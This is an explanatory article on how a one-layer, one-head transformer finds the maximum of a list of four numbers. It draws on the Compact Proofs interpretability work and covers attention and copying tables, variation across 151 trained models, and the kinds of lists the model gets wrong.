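# How a One-Layer Attention Transformer Finds the Largest Number in a List, and What Can Be Proved About It

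## The task and the parts of the model

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes a list of symbols, or tokens, and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different places in the list. Large language models are transformers with dozens of layers, but a transformer with one layer and one attention head can learn the toy task Max-of-K almost without error. The input is a list of K whole numbers, and the correct output is the largest of them. The network gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to. It is small enough that researchers can read this mechanism from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and then use the mechanism to prove that the network answers correctly on at least a stated share of all possible lists. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does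 both. Mechanistic interpretability means working out, from a network's weights, which algorithm the network runs.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In the main experiments, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. For the list [40, 62, 3, 0], the right answer is the maximum, 62. The largest number below the maximum, here 40, is called the runner-up. The model computes 64 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and predicts the number with the highest logit. *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of seminar slides by Gross, shows some of one trained model's logits for this list: 32.6 for 62, 16.8 for 61, 0.6 for 63 and −10 for 0. The model correctly predicts 62, with a logit almost 16 points higher than the one for 61.

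The model has no practical use, because a one-line program can find a maximum, but it is convenient to study because a computer can run it on every possible input. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists of four numbers. *Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute, 2024), the slides of a later talk on the project, gives five lines of code that run the model on each list, compare the number with the top logit to the true maximum, and count the matches. Jason Gross, who led the project, told Filan (2025) in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that this takes a minute to a minute and a half. Researchers therefore know the model's exact accuracy and can check any explanation of the model, or any figure proved about it, against that accuracy.

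This advantage disappears quickly as lists get longer, because each extra number means 64 times as many possible lists. Gross and colleagues estimate that checking every list of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3 took. (In the interview, Gross compared the computation to training GPT-4, which is far too low by the paper's own figure.) They found the check feasible only for lists of up to four numbers.

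Gross and colleagues also chose a small model because formal reasoning about software is laborious. They point out that engineers have verified very few large programs, none of them comparable to a large transformer, and that any verification project takes a lot of work before it yields anything. They wanted the simplest setting in which to test whether formal reasoning about a model's behavior can take less computation than running the model on every input.

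The task is harder for the network than for a person. The network receives the 64 tokens as unrelated symbols, and nothing in the input marks 62 as larger than 61. It has to learn any ordering it uses from examples.

The architecture and the method of analyzing it come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small language models at the AI company Anthropic. Gross's team began with a preliminary experiment on lists of two numbers, then extended it to longer lists. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the project. The task has since become an exercise for newcomers. Bau Lab published *Max of List* (2026), a public puzzle in which readers reverse-engineer a model with one attention layer that finds the largest of several numbers between 0 and 9.

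### From four tokens to 64 logits

The model works on vectors of 32 numbers, and 32 is its width. The first step turns each token of the list into such a vector. A table of token embeddings holds one vector for each of the 64 possible numbers, and a table of position embeddings holds one for each of the four places in the list. The model looks up both and adds them. Write $t_0, t_1, t_2, t_3$ for the tokens, $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $p_i$ for the embedding of position $i$. The vector at position $i$ is then

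$$x_i = e_{t_i} + p_i .$$

In the list [40, 62, 3, 0], the vector at position 1 (counting from 0) is the embedding of the number 62 plus the embedding of position 1. The number and position embeddings both start out random, and training sets their values.

The attention head then moves information between positions. In this kind of transformer, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole list, and the model gives its answer there. The token in the last position is called the query token. In the example it is 0. It has no special role in the task, because the maximum can be at any position.

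The head first computes how strongly the last position should draw on each of the four, itself included. It multiplies the last vector by a 32-by-32 query matrix $W_Q$ and each of the four vectors by a key matrix $W_K$ of the same size. The dot product of the two results (multiply them entry by entry and add up) is the attention score. Dividing by the square root of the width gives the scaled attention score:

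$$s_i = \frac{x_3 W_Q W_K^{T} x_i^{T}}{\sqrt{32}} .$$

Four scores can be any four numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into weights $a_i$ that are positive and sum to one:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\exp(s_0)+\exp(s_1)+\exp(s_2)+\exp(s_3)} .$$

For example, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become weights of about 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to all four leaves the weights unchanged. A token that scores one point higher than another gets *e* (about 2.72) times as much weight, and one that scores two points higher gets about 7.4 times as much, so modest differences in score become large differences in weight. No weight is zero, so every number in the list has at least a slight influence on the answer. A number that occurs twice receives weight at both positions.

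The weights settle how much the last position takes from each place. Two more 32-by-32 matrices, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$, settle what it takes. The head multiplies each $x_i$ by both, scales the result by $a_i$ and adds up the four. The model then adds this sum to the vector that was already in the last place, $x_3$, which has thus also traveled around the head unchanged. Finally an unembedding matrix $W_U$, with 32 rows and 64 columns, converts the total into the 64 logits:

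$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_3 + \sum_{i=0}^{3} a_i\, x_i W_V W_O\Big) W_U .$$

That is the whole model. It has 8,320 weights, and Gross described such networks to Filan as in some sense the simplest transformers imaginable.

An ordinary language model also has multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layer normalization and biases, which the maximum-finding model lacks. An MLP is a block of artificial neurons that follows each attention layer and transforms each position's vector separately. Layer normalization rescales vectors before they enter a layer, and biases add constants at various points. Elhage and colleagues had also left these parts out of their own small models. They regarded biases and layer normalization as complications of little substance, which can largely be folded into the neighboring weights. They called leaving out the MLPs a drastic simplification and a major weakness, and did it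 partly because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs. The maximum-finding model has the same limitation, but without these parts, softmax is its only step that goes beyond adding and multiplying, which makes the rest of the analysis possible.

### Three paths and five tables

The individual matrices are hard to interpret. An entry of $W_V$ connects one of 32 unlabeled dimensions to another, and neither stands for anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues get around this by multiplying the formula out, so that a product of layers becomes a sum of paths, each of which starts at the input tokens and ends at the output. For a single head the logits come apart into

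$$\text{logits} = \sum_{i=0}^{3} a_i\, \big(x_i W_V W_O W_U\big) + x_3 W_U .$$

The term on the right is the direct path, the query token's own contribution, which bypasses the head. The bracket is what attending to position $i$ adds to each possible answer, and is called the OV circuit, after the output and value matrices. The weights $a_i$ come from the QK circuit, the product of query and key matrices inside the attention score, which determines where the head attends.

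Because of this separation, the logits are a linear function of the tokens when the attention weights are held fixed. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records the attention weights, and then runs it again with those weights fixed. The second run is linear, so the model's only nonlinearity is in how the four weights $a_i$ depend on the tokens.

It also shows a restriction on what one head can compute. The query token affects how much weight a 62 receives, but not the 64 numbers that are multiplied by that weight and added to the logits. In language models, this causes a particular kind of error. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, and as a result also makes "keep … in bay" more likely. The restriction should matter much less for finding a maximum, because a 62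 in the list is evidence for the answer 62 no matter which number comes last.

One more split separates what depends on a token's value from what depends on its place. The correct answer never depends on the order of the list, but a model with position embeddings might, so it helps to have the two influences in separate tables. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the four position embeddings. Each vector is then the sum of a token part and a position part:

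$$x_i = (e_{t_i} + \bar p) + (p_i - \bar p) .$$

The token part represents the number in an average place, and the position part represents only how far place $i$ departs from that average. The query token is always in the last place, so its vector doesn't need to be split and remains $e_q + p_3$ for query token $q$. Putting these vectors into the formula gives five tables. Gross and colleagues name each table after the matrices multiplied to produce it, with E for the token embedding and P for the position embedding.

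| Table | Definition | Size | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE (attention table) | $(e_q + p_3)\,W_Q W_K^T\,(e_t + \bar p)^T$ | 64 × 64 | attention score from query token *q* to token *t*, leaving position out |
| EQKP | $(e_q + p_3)\,W_Q W_K^T\,(p_i - \bar p)^T$ | 64 × 4 | correction to that score for a token in place *i* |
| EVOU (copying table) | $(e_t + \bar p)\,W_V W_O W_U$ | 64 × 64 | what attending to token *t* adds to the logit of each answer |
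| PVOU | $(p_i - \bar p)\,W_V W_O W_U$ | 4 × 64 | correction to that addition for place *i* |
| EU (direct path) | $(e_q + p_3)\,W_U$ | 64 × 64 | what query token *q* adds to the logit of each answer without attention |

In terms of the tables, the whole model is

$$s_i = \frac{\text{EQKE}[t_3, t_i] + \text{EQKP}[t_3, i]}{\sqrt{32}}, \qquad \text{logits} = \sum_{i=0}^{3} a_i \big(\text{EVOU}[t_i] + \text{PVOU}[i]\big) + \text{EU}[t_3] .$$

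For [40, 62, 3, 0], the query token is 0, so we take the entries for 40, 62, 3 and 0 from row 0 of the attention table. We add the small position correction to each entry, divide by √32, and apply softmax to get four weights. We then use these weights to average rows 40, 62, 3 and 0 of the copying table, with their position corrections, into one row of 64 numbers. Adding row 0 of the direct path gives the logits. The direct path adds the same 64 numbers for every list that ends in 0, so by itself it cannot help the model tell 62 from 40.

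The tables reproduce the original logits exactly, apart from rounding. Each row and column stands for a number, a place in the list or a possible answer, so a person can understand the labels. In the language models that Elhage and colleagues describe, which have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table of the EVOU kind has some 2.5 billion entries, and they concede that nobody can hold such a model in their head. Here the largest tables have 4,096 entries and fit in one picture. A correct account of the model has to describe the pattern in each table and identify the tables whose entries are too small to matter, as those in the two position tables turn out to be.

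### Training and accuracy

Gross and colleagues trained 151 models of this design that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Each model trained on 384,000 random lists, in 3,000 steps of 128 lists, with AdamW, a standard algorithm for adjusting weights. One run took less than an hour on a single processor, without a graphics card. Those lists are less than 2.5% of all possible lists, so a model could not do well on the rest by memorizing the ones it trained on.

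The training procedure picks each number uniformly at random from 0 to 63, so large maxima are far more common than small ones. Only one list in 16 has no number above 31, and more than half have a maximum of 53 or higher. Mistakes on lists of small numbers therefore have very little effect on the training loss or on the accuracy figure, which counts every list equally.

The 151 models have a mean accuracy of 0.9992 on all 16.8 million lists, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. A model of average accuracy gets about 13,000 lists wrong. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a standard deviation this large with a mean this close to 1 implies that some models do noticeably worse than the rest. The model on Gross's slides answers 99.73% of the lists correctly and gets about 45,000 wrong.

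## How the head finds and copies the largest token

The attention head scores each token separately, whereas a program that looks for a maximum usually compares numbers with one another and keeps the larger each time. Each score depends only on the token and the query token, plus a small correction for position. For a given query token and position, 62 therefore gets the same score whether or not 40 is also in the list. Only the softmax combines the scores. This procedure finds the maximum if larger tokens always have higher scores, and the attention table shows whether they do.

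### Monotone attention scores

An attention score is monotone if, for every query token, a larger attended token gets a higher score:

$$\text{EQKE}[q,t'] > \text{EQKE}[q,t] \quad \text{for every } q \text{ and every pair } t' > t .$$

Each of the table's 64 rows then rises from left to right without exception.

This is a stronger property than giving the highest score to the maximum of one particular list. Suppose that in row 0 of the table, 62 has the highest score, but 3 scores higher than 40. The head attends correctly in the list [40, 62, 3, 0] because 62 has the highest score. In [40, 3, 3, 0], where 40 is the maximum, it attends more to each 3 than to 40. Someone who looks at the attention weights on only a handful of lists can easily miss a fault like this.

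The task requires slightly less than a monotone score. The query token is always in the list, so no smaller token can be the maximum. For query token 50, each token from 50 up must score higher than every smaller token, but tokens 0 to 49 can be in any order among themselves. For query token 0, the whole row must be in order.

A monotone score doesn't have to rise by the same amount from each token to the next, as a linear one does. It might rise by 0.01 from 40 to 41 and by 5 from 41 to 42. After the softmax, a rise of 0.01 gives 41 only 1% more weight than 40, so the head would attend to both almost equally and output a blend of the two. The token with the highest score gets the most attention, and how much more it gets depends on the slope, which is the average rise in scaled score per unit.

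### One pattern in the attention table

Gross and colleagues first closely examined one of their 151 models, the one with random seed 123. In a heat map of its attention table, the color changes steadily from left to right, as the attended token grows, but hardly changes from top to bottom, as the query token changes. They used singular value decomposition to measure how much of the table this pattern accounts for.

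This is a way of writing any table as a sum of simpler ones. Each of the simpler tables works like a multiplication table: it has one number for every row and one for every column, and each entry is the product of the two. If $u$ is the list of row numbers and $v$ the list of column numbers, then

$$\text{EQKE} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^T + \dots$$

The numbers in each list are scaled so that their squares add up to one, so the singular value $\sigma$ gives the size of the term. The terms are ordered from largest to smallest. A table that needs only one term has rank one, and all its rows are multiples of a single row. The attention table may need up to 32 terms, because the scores are computed from vectors of 32 numbers.

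The table almost has rank one. Across the 151 models, the largest singular value is 7800 ± 380 (mean and standard deviation) and the next is 13 ± 3, about 620 times smaller. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries, and the leading term accounts for more than 99.99% of that sum, even if all the remaining terms were as large as the second.

The two lists in the leading term explain the picture. The list for the query tokens is nearly constant, with values of about 0.1243. If it were exactly constant, each of its 64 values would be 1/8, because their squares must add up to one. The list for the attended tokens, the key side, rises from token 0 to token 63. Multiplying the lists gives a score that grows with the attended token and is much the same for every query token.

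Gross and colleagues found that the scaled score rises by an average of 1.236 ± 0.056 when the attended token rises by one. Each token therefore gets exp(1.236), or about 3.4, times as much weight as the token one smaller. This ratio compounds, so a token gets about 12 times as much weight as one smaller by two, 41 times as much as one smaller by three, and more than 200,000 times as much as one smaller by ten.

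The near-constant query side also makes the problem easier for the network. Query token 0 needs the complete order from 0 to 63. If the other 63 rows are positive multiples of its row, they have the same order, so training can get all 64 rows right by getting that one right, rather than learning a separate way of ordering the numbers for each query token.

The query side does vary a little. Its 64 numbers have squares that add up to one and an average of 0.1243, so their standard deviation must be about 0.013, roughly a tenth of the average. The slope should therefore vary by about a tenth from one query token to another. This variation appears in the heat map as faint light and dark bands, which Gross and colleagues take to mean that some query tokens focus attention on large numbers better than others. The predicted variation also fits the slopes they measured within the seed-123 model,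 which are 1.22 ± 0.13 when each pair of tokens is weighted by the number of lists it represents. A token gets 3.0 times the weight of the one below it at a slope of 1.1 and 3.9 times at a slope of 1.37, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

Both "linear" and "monotone" are slight idealizations. Gross and colleagues call the key side nearly linear. With the singular value and query side given above, a perfectly straight key side could rise by at most about 1.16 per unit. The measured average is higher, so the key side must be steeper in some stretches than in others. The key side of the leading term rises throughout, but the full table also contains smaller terms, and they describe attention as only "mostly" monotonic. These smaller terms are tiny in practice. If the second term were spread evenly over the table, it would change each scaled score by about 0.04, compared with a step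 of 1.24 from one token to the next. The smaller terms cause far more trouble in proofs, which have to allow for their worst possible effect.

### The copying table

After attending to the largest token, the model must still output it as the answer. The head copies token *t* if the largest entry in row *t* of the copying table (EVOU) is on the diagonal, which is the entry for answer *t*.

The diagonal entry exceeds the average off-diagonal entry by 21.68 ± 0.83 points. It is the largest entry in nearly every row, including the rows for all tokens above about 6.6 ± 1.2. The exceptions are rows for the smallest numbers, which matter only when every number in the list is very small.

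Like the attention table, this table has to pass through 32 dimensions, so its rank is at most 32. It therefore can't have one high value along the diagonal and one low value everywhere else, which would require a rank of at least 63. Putting the largest entry of each row in the right place requires a much lower rank. For example, a table with the entry $2ta - a^2$ for token *t* and answer *a* has rank two, yet the largest entry in every row is at $a = t$, though the entries for neighboring answers are only slightly smaller. Gross and colleagues establish what the trained table does, but they don't explain how the value, output and unembedding matrices produce it in 32 dimensions. This is the least understood part of the mechanism and the part of their proofs they had the least success shortening.

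### Position and the direct path

The account so far leaves out three of the model's five tables: the two with position corrections and the direct path.

The position corrections to attention have an average size of 0.31 ± 0.18 in the scaled score, about a quarter of the score difference between two tokens that differ by one. To reverse the order of two such tokens, the corrections at their positions would typically have to differ by more than 1.2. Gross and colleagues tested whether the corrections matter by setting them all to zero (zero ablation) and measuring accuracy again. Mean accuracy went from 0.9992 ± 0.0015 to 0.9993 ± 0.0011. This change is far smaller than the spread among models, so the models' accuracy does not depend on the corrections, which may even do slight harm in a few models. Attention therefore depends on which tokens the list contains and not on their order, except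 that the last token has a small influence.

The position corrections to copying are also negligible. The direct path matters a little more. Its entries have an average size of 2.54 ± 0.20, about a ninth of the diagonal's lead in the copying table. In the seed-123 model, they slightly favor larger answers, whatever the query token is, and also slightly favor the query token as the answer. Gross and colleagues attribute the first pattern to the predominance of large maxima in the training data. Both patterns would be sensible in a guess based only on the last number, which is the maximum in about 26% of lists. But attention provides far better evidence, and the direct path's guess rarely affects the outcome.

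### One list from scores to answer

In the list [17, 50, 47, 30], the maximum, 50, and the runner-up, 47, are closer together than in most lists, close enough for the runner-up to receive a visible amount of attention. We assume the model has the average slope of 1.236 and no position corrections. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the score of 50 to zero and measure the other scores relative to it.

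| Token | Scaled score relative to 50 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | −33 × 1.236 = −40.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | practically 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.976 |
| 47 | −3 × 1.236 = −3.7 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 30 (query token) | −20 × 1.236 = −24.7 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | practically 0 |

The exponentials add up to about 1.025, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The head puts 97.6% of its attention on the maximum and nearly all the rest on the runner-up. The query token gets almost none, although the head attends from its position.

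Next, the head averages the copying table's rows with these weights. To a first approximation, each row is 21.7 on the diagonal, for the token itself, and zero for every wrong answer. The logit for 50 is then 0.976 × 21.7 = 21.2, the logit for 47 is 0.024 × 21.7 = 0.5, and all other logits are zero. The direct path raises or lowers some logits by about 2.5, far too little to close a gap of more than 20, so the model answers 50.

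In a trained model the rows aren't flat, and the closest competitor is often an answer adjacent in value to the maximum rather than the runner-up. In the list [40, 62, 3, 0] from the previous section, the runner-up is 22 below the maximum, so at the average slope it would get about a trillionth of the attention. The logits for this list in Gross's slides should therefore be almost exactly row 62 of the copying table plus the direct path. The answer 61 is not in the list, but its logit of 16.8 is far higher than those of 63 and 0.

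Gross and colleagues report that when the seed-123 model attends to the maximum, the right answer leads every wrong answer in that row by at least 7 points in about 96% of cases. They also report that the highest entry in a row exceeds the lowest by 43.4 ± 9.0 points. Full attention to a token other than the maximum could therefore favor a wrong answer over the right one, typically by 43 points.

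These figures give a more cautious estimate for [17, 50, 47, 30]. Attention to 50 puts the right answer at least 0.976 × 7 = 6.8 points ahead. Attention to 47 reduces that lead by at most about 0.024 × 43 = 1.0 point, leaving 5.8 points before counting the direct path. The answer is still 50, but with less than half the margin that the flat approximation gave.

The same reasoning explains why the model does well on most lists. In 88% of lists, every number other than the maximum is at least three below it. At the average slope, the maximum then gets at least 93% of the attention, even if all three other tokens are exactly three below. The contents of the other tokens' rows matter little in such lists, but much more when the runner-up is only one or two below the maximum.

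### Variation across 151 training runs

Gross and colleagues worked out this mechanism from one model and then measured the same quantities in all 151.

| Quantity | Mean ± standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal's lead in the copying table | 21.68 ± 0.83 | 4% |
| Slope of the attention score | 1.236 ± 0.056 | 5% |
| Largest singular value of the attention table | 7800 ± 380 | 5% |
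| Size of direct-path entries | 2.54 ± 0.20 | 8% |
| Second singular value of the attention table | 13.1 ± 2.8 | 21% |
| Size of position corrections to attention | 0.31 ± 0.18 | 58% |

The quantities the mechanism depends on differ by about 5% between models. Those it doesn't need differ more, and the position corrections differ by more than 50%. Training apparently determines the features that affect the answer, while the others depend largely on the random seed.

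Averages could hide a few models that work differently. Gross and colleagues therefore drew the five tables for models across the range, including the least and most accurate and those whose attention tables are closest to and furthest from rank one. They conclude that there isn't much variation. This is good evidence that the outcome doesn't depend on a lucky seed. But the 151 models share one architecture, one training procedure and one distribution of lists, so the comparison can't show what a different setup would produce.

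### Other models trained to find a maximum

The most similar models are another 604 that Gross and colleagues trained on longer lists: 151 each for lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and 151 for lists of 10 numbers that run up to 127. Their mean accuracies, estimated from samples, lie between 0.995 and 0.999. Proofs that rely on the near-rank-one attention table also give useful accuracy bounds for these models. They could not do so if the attention scores were out of order. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) analyzes a separately trained one-head model for lists of ten numbers. That model has nearly the same tables and gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.9999.

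There is less evidence from other people's models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Transformers* (Thaker, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes one-layer, one-head models that also have a width of 32 and a vocabulary of 64 numbers. On lists of two or three numbers, accuracy on held-out lists levelled off at about 96%, and the errors were mostly between close values, such as answering 53 for [53, 54] and 44 for [44, 45, 15]. A model trained on lists of one to ten numbers, padded with zeros, reached 99.92%. Thaker suggests that the first model had never seen some pairs of numbers because whole lists such as [44, 45] were held out, whereas the longer lists contain almost every pair somewhere.

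The attention patterns in Thaker's study are consistent with a monotone score. In [2, 40] and [50, 42], the last position attends to the larger number. In a list that the model gets wrong, attention is split between the two numbers, as it would be if the score's slope were too small. But the study examines attention only on selected lists and leaves the weights to future work. It shows that the maximum gets the highest score in those lists, which is weaker evidence than a table covering all lists.

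The mechanism also depends on each number being a single token. Thaker split numbers of up to five digits into separate digits and trained a model with one layer and one head to reproduce the larger of two numbers. Its accuracy was about 60%. Given 80828 and 31326, it output 81826, which mixes digits from both. A score that ranks single digits cannot rank whole numbers, because the final 8 in 80828 carries no information about the digits before it. With two layers and two heads, accuracy rose to almost 100%.

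Bau Lab made the same distinction in its April 2026 puzzle, which has a one-layer model for single-digit numbers and a harder version with numbers up to 99 written as two digits. The harder version's model has two attention layers because it must first combine the digits. Both models are 100% accurate, but how they work is largely undocumented. Submissions closed on April 30, and Bau Lab's index of the monthly series, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, listed no solutions in August 2026.

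The easier model has one partial analysis, the unsigned and unfinished notes *April 2026 Puzzle 1(a)*. This model has a width of 64 and four attention heads, and it gives its answer at a special marker after the list. In a sample of 10,000 lists, one head always attended more to a maximum than to any other number, and it put 99% of its attention there on average. The query token is always the marker, so only one row of the head's attention table matters, and that row has ten scores. If the head picks the maximum in lists that contain every pair of digits, those scores must be in ascending order, at least when position effects are small. So the head very probably has a monotone score.

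We don't yet know whether this head also copies the largest token. The notes propose the right test, which is to compute the head's ten-by-ten copying table and check whether the diagonal dominates, but they don't report the result. They also don't establish that the other three heads are unnecessary. One of these puts 44% of its attention on the maximum and another puts 17%, so the heads may partly duplicate each other's work. Testing this would require removing the heads one at a time, and in pairs, and counting the errors.

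## Which lists the model gets wrong

Softmax gives every token a nonzero weight, so the attention head outputs a weighted mixture of all the numbers in the list. This mixture only approximates the maximum, and the model answers correctly when the approximation is good enough for the correct number to have the largest logit. The model can fail when several tokens just below the maximum receive too much attention. It can also fail when every number in the list is very small, because the head copies the smallest numbers badly.

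### One maximum against several runners-up

A simplified version of the model shows where the limit lies. Assume that all tokens copy equally well, so that full attention to token *t* adds a fixed amount *D* to the logit for *t* and nothing to any other logit. Assume also that the scaled attention score rises by exactly *b* whenever the token rises by one, and leave out position and the direct path. Now take a list with one maximum and *c* copies of a runner-up that is smaller by a gap *g*, and let any other tokens be too small to matter. The exponential of the maximum's score is $e^{bg}$ times that of each copy of the runner-up, so the weights are

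$$a_{\text{max}} = \frac{e^{bg}}{e^{bg}+c}, \qquad a_{\text{runner-up, all copies}} = \frac{c}{e^{bg}+c} .$$

Each logit is *D* times the corresponding weight, so *D* and the denominator cancel when we compare the two. The model is right when

$$e^{bg} > c .$$

The maximum must outweigh all the copies combined, because each copy raises the same wrong logit. If the maximum occurs *r* times, the condition becomes $r\,e^{bg} > c$.

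At the average slope of 1.236, one maximum therefore tolerates three copies of a runner-up that is one smaller ($e^{bg}$ is 3.4), eleven copies of one that is two smaller (11.8), and forty at a gap of three (40.8). A list of four numbers has room for only three copies, so the simplified model never gets such a list wrong. At a gap of one, though, it comes close:

| List | Gap | Weight on the maximum | Weight on the three runners-up | Lead of the right answer (*D* = 21.7) |
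|---|---|---|---|---|
| [63, 62, 62, 62] | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| [63, 61, 61, 61] | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 12.9 |
| [63, 60, 60, 60] | 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 18.7 |

A lead of 1.5 points is smaller than a typical entry of the direct path, about 2.5. The direct path slightly favors the query token, which is 62 (the wrong answer) in [63, 62, 62, 62] and 63 (the right answer) in [62, 62, 62, 63]. A model might therefore fail on the first list and pass on the second, although both contain the same numbers. Lists with three copies of a number one below the maximum also need a slope above ln 3, or 1.10, and in the seed-123 model a slope one standard deviation below average is 1.09.

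Longer lists can hold more copies of the second-largest number, so the simplified model needs a steeper slope to get them all right. A list of 20 numbers can have one maximum and 19 copies of the number just below it, which requires a slope above ln 19, or about 2.94. With a slope of 1.236, the model fails on [63, 62, 62, 62, 62] and on any longer list of the same form. Only about one in 5,000 random lists of 20 numbers has a single maximum and at least four copies of the number just below it.

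These figures for longer lists are derived from the simplified model, whose slope comes from models trained on lists of four numbers. The models that Gross and colleagues trained on longer lists may have different slopes. Their models for 20 numbers get an estimated one list in 200 wrong on average, and repeated runners-up at a slope of 1.236 would account for only a small part of those errors.

Repetition is essential to this kind of failure. If all the numbers in a list are different, the worst case is a run such as 63, 62, 61, 60 and so on. Relative to the weight on the maximum, the competing tokens then have a total weight of

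$$e^{-b}+e^{-2b}+e^{-3b}+\dots < \frac{1}{e^{b}-1} \approx 0.41 .$$

The maximum gets at least 71% of the attention, however long the list is. The second-largest number gets at most 29% of the maximum's weight, so the right answer leads by at least about 11 points. The remaining numbers barely affect the result.

### A failure that neither table shows

The simplified model answers 62 for [63, 62, 62, 62, 62], even though every row of its attention table is in perfect order and the largest entry in its copying table is always on the diagonal. Someone who inspected the two tables one at a time would not find this problem.

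The reason lies in how the tables combine. Elhage and colleagues described one-layer models without MLPs as collections of rules of the form "if the query token is *q* and token *t* occurs earlier, raise the logit for *a*." We can read such rules from the tables; for instance, with query token 0, an earlier 61 favors the answer 61. But the softmax divides the exponential of each token's attention score by the sum of these exponentials over the whole list, so a rule's strength also depends on tokens that aren't part of the rule. The same rule for 61 applies to [61, 3, 0, 0] and [61, 63, 0, 0]. In the first list, nearly all the attention goes to 61, which adds about 21.7 points to its own logit. In the second, 61 receives only 8% of the attention and adds about 1.7 points.

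A one-layer model can do more than apply a fixed set of three-token rules, because attending more to one token means attending less to the others. The head relies on this when a large maximum draws attention away from the smaller numbers. But many copies of 62 can also draw attention away from a single 63, which can cause an error. Finding the lists the model gets wrong therefore requires analyzing together the attention scores, the copying strengths and how often each number appears.

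### Uneven copying

The simplified model makes no errors on lists of four, whereas the average trained model gets about 13,000 wrong. Its least realistic assumption is that all tokens copy equally well. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers*, a blog post by Alex Gibson, a coauthor of *Compact Proofs*, works out the condition without that assumption. The softmax denominator is the same for every logit, so it drops out of any comparison between two answers. In the notation used here, the model prefers the maximum *m* to another answer *a* when

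$$\sum_{i} e^{s_i}\Big(\text{EVOU}[t_i,m]-\text{EVOU}[t_i,a]+\text{PVOU}[i,m]-\text{PVOU}[i,a]+\text{EU}[q,m]-\text{EU}[q,a]\Big) > 0 .$$

For each wrong answer *a*, every position in the list contributes one term to a sum. The term is positive if that position favors the maximum *m* over *a* and negative if it favors *a*. The factor $e^{s_i}$ gives the most weight to the terms for large tokens. The model is correct if the sum is positive for every *a*.

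Without the small position and direct-path terms, the condition for one maximum and *c* copies of a runner-up *r* is again simple. Let $L_m$ be the lead of *m* over *r* in the maximum's row of the copying table, and $L_r$ the lead of *r* over *m* in the runner-up's row. Then *m* beats *r* if

$$e^{bg} > c\,\frac{L_r}{L_m} .$$

If the two leads are equal, this is the earlier condition. If the maximum copies weakly and the runner-up strongly, fewer copies of the runner-up are enough to cause an error. Suppose the gap is one and the maximum's row gives it a lead of only 7 points. Three copies of the runner-up then cause an error if the runner-up's row gives it a lead of more than 8 points, two copies if the lead is more than 12, and a single copy if it is more than 24.

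Gross and colleagues compare the lead of at least 7 points that the right answer typically has in the seed-123 model with the 43 or so points by which full attention to another token could favor a wrong one. They divide the 43 points by the factor by which the maximum outweighs the other token. At a gap of one, that factor is a little over 3, and the worst contribution is about 13 points. At a gap of three it is 1.1, and at a gap of four 0.3. The same calculation gives the value for a gap of two and the totals for three such tokens:

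| Gap | Worst contribution of one token | Worst contribution of three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 38 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

A lead of 7 points is safe from every value in the last two rows, at least before we count the direct path. At a gap of two, it is safe from one runner-up but not from two or three. At a gap of one, even a single runner-up could overturn it.

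The worst case at a gap of one is probably much worse than the typical case. For 61 to hurt the answer 62 by the full 43 points, 62 would have to be the lowest entry in row 61 of the copying table. The logits on Gross's slides suggest that answers near the attended number score higher than distant ones. When the head attends to 62, the answer 62 leads 61 by only about 16 points but leads 0 by more than 42. If row 61 has a similar shape, it favors 61 over 62 by about as much as row 62 favors 62 over 61, and the simple condition $e^{bg} > c$ is nearly right for these two tokens. One list from one model can't establish that this holds for all neighboring pairs, and the errors show that it doesn't hold for some.

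### Lists of very small numbers

On a list such as [3, 1, 2, 0], the model can give the wrong answer even when the head attends to the right token. In the seed-123 model, the largest entry in each of the copying table's rows for tokens 0 to 5 is off the diagonal. When the maximum is one of these tokens, more attention to it wouldn't help, because its row has a larger entry for another answer.

This failure is unsurprising given the training data, because a small token's row affects the output only when every other number in the list is also small. Among 384,000 random training lists, we would expect about 23,000 to have a maximum of 63, but only 15 to have a maximum of 5 and about two to have no number above 2. The model therefore had almost no chance to learn to copy the smallest tokens.

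If we take 6 as the largest number that a typical model copies unreliably, the affected lists are those with no number above 6. There are 7⁴ = 2,401 of them, about 0.014% of all lists. The model may still get some of them right, since the direct path also contributes to the logits. But the numbers in these lists are also close together. The runner-up is exactly one below the maximum in 46% of them, compared with 6% of all lists, so many combine weak copying with attention divided between the top two numbers.

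### Average accuracy and the worst case

For lists of four numbers, we can count exactly how many belong to each dangerous group.

| Kind of list | Example | Number of lists | Share of all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maximum, three tokens one below it | [63, 62, 62, 62] | 252 | 0.0015% |
| One maximum, two tokens one below it, one smaller | [63, 62, 62, 20] | 23,436 | 0.14% |
| One maximum, one token one below it, two smaller | [63, 62, 20, 5] | 976,500 | 5.8% |
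| No number above 6 | [3, 1, 2, 0] | 2,401 | 0.014% |

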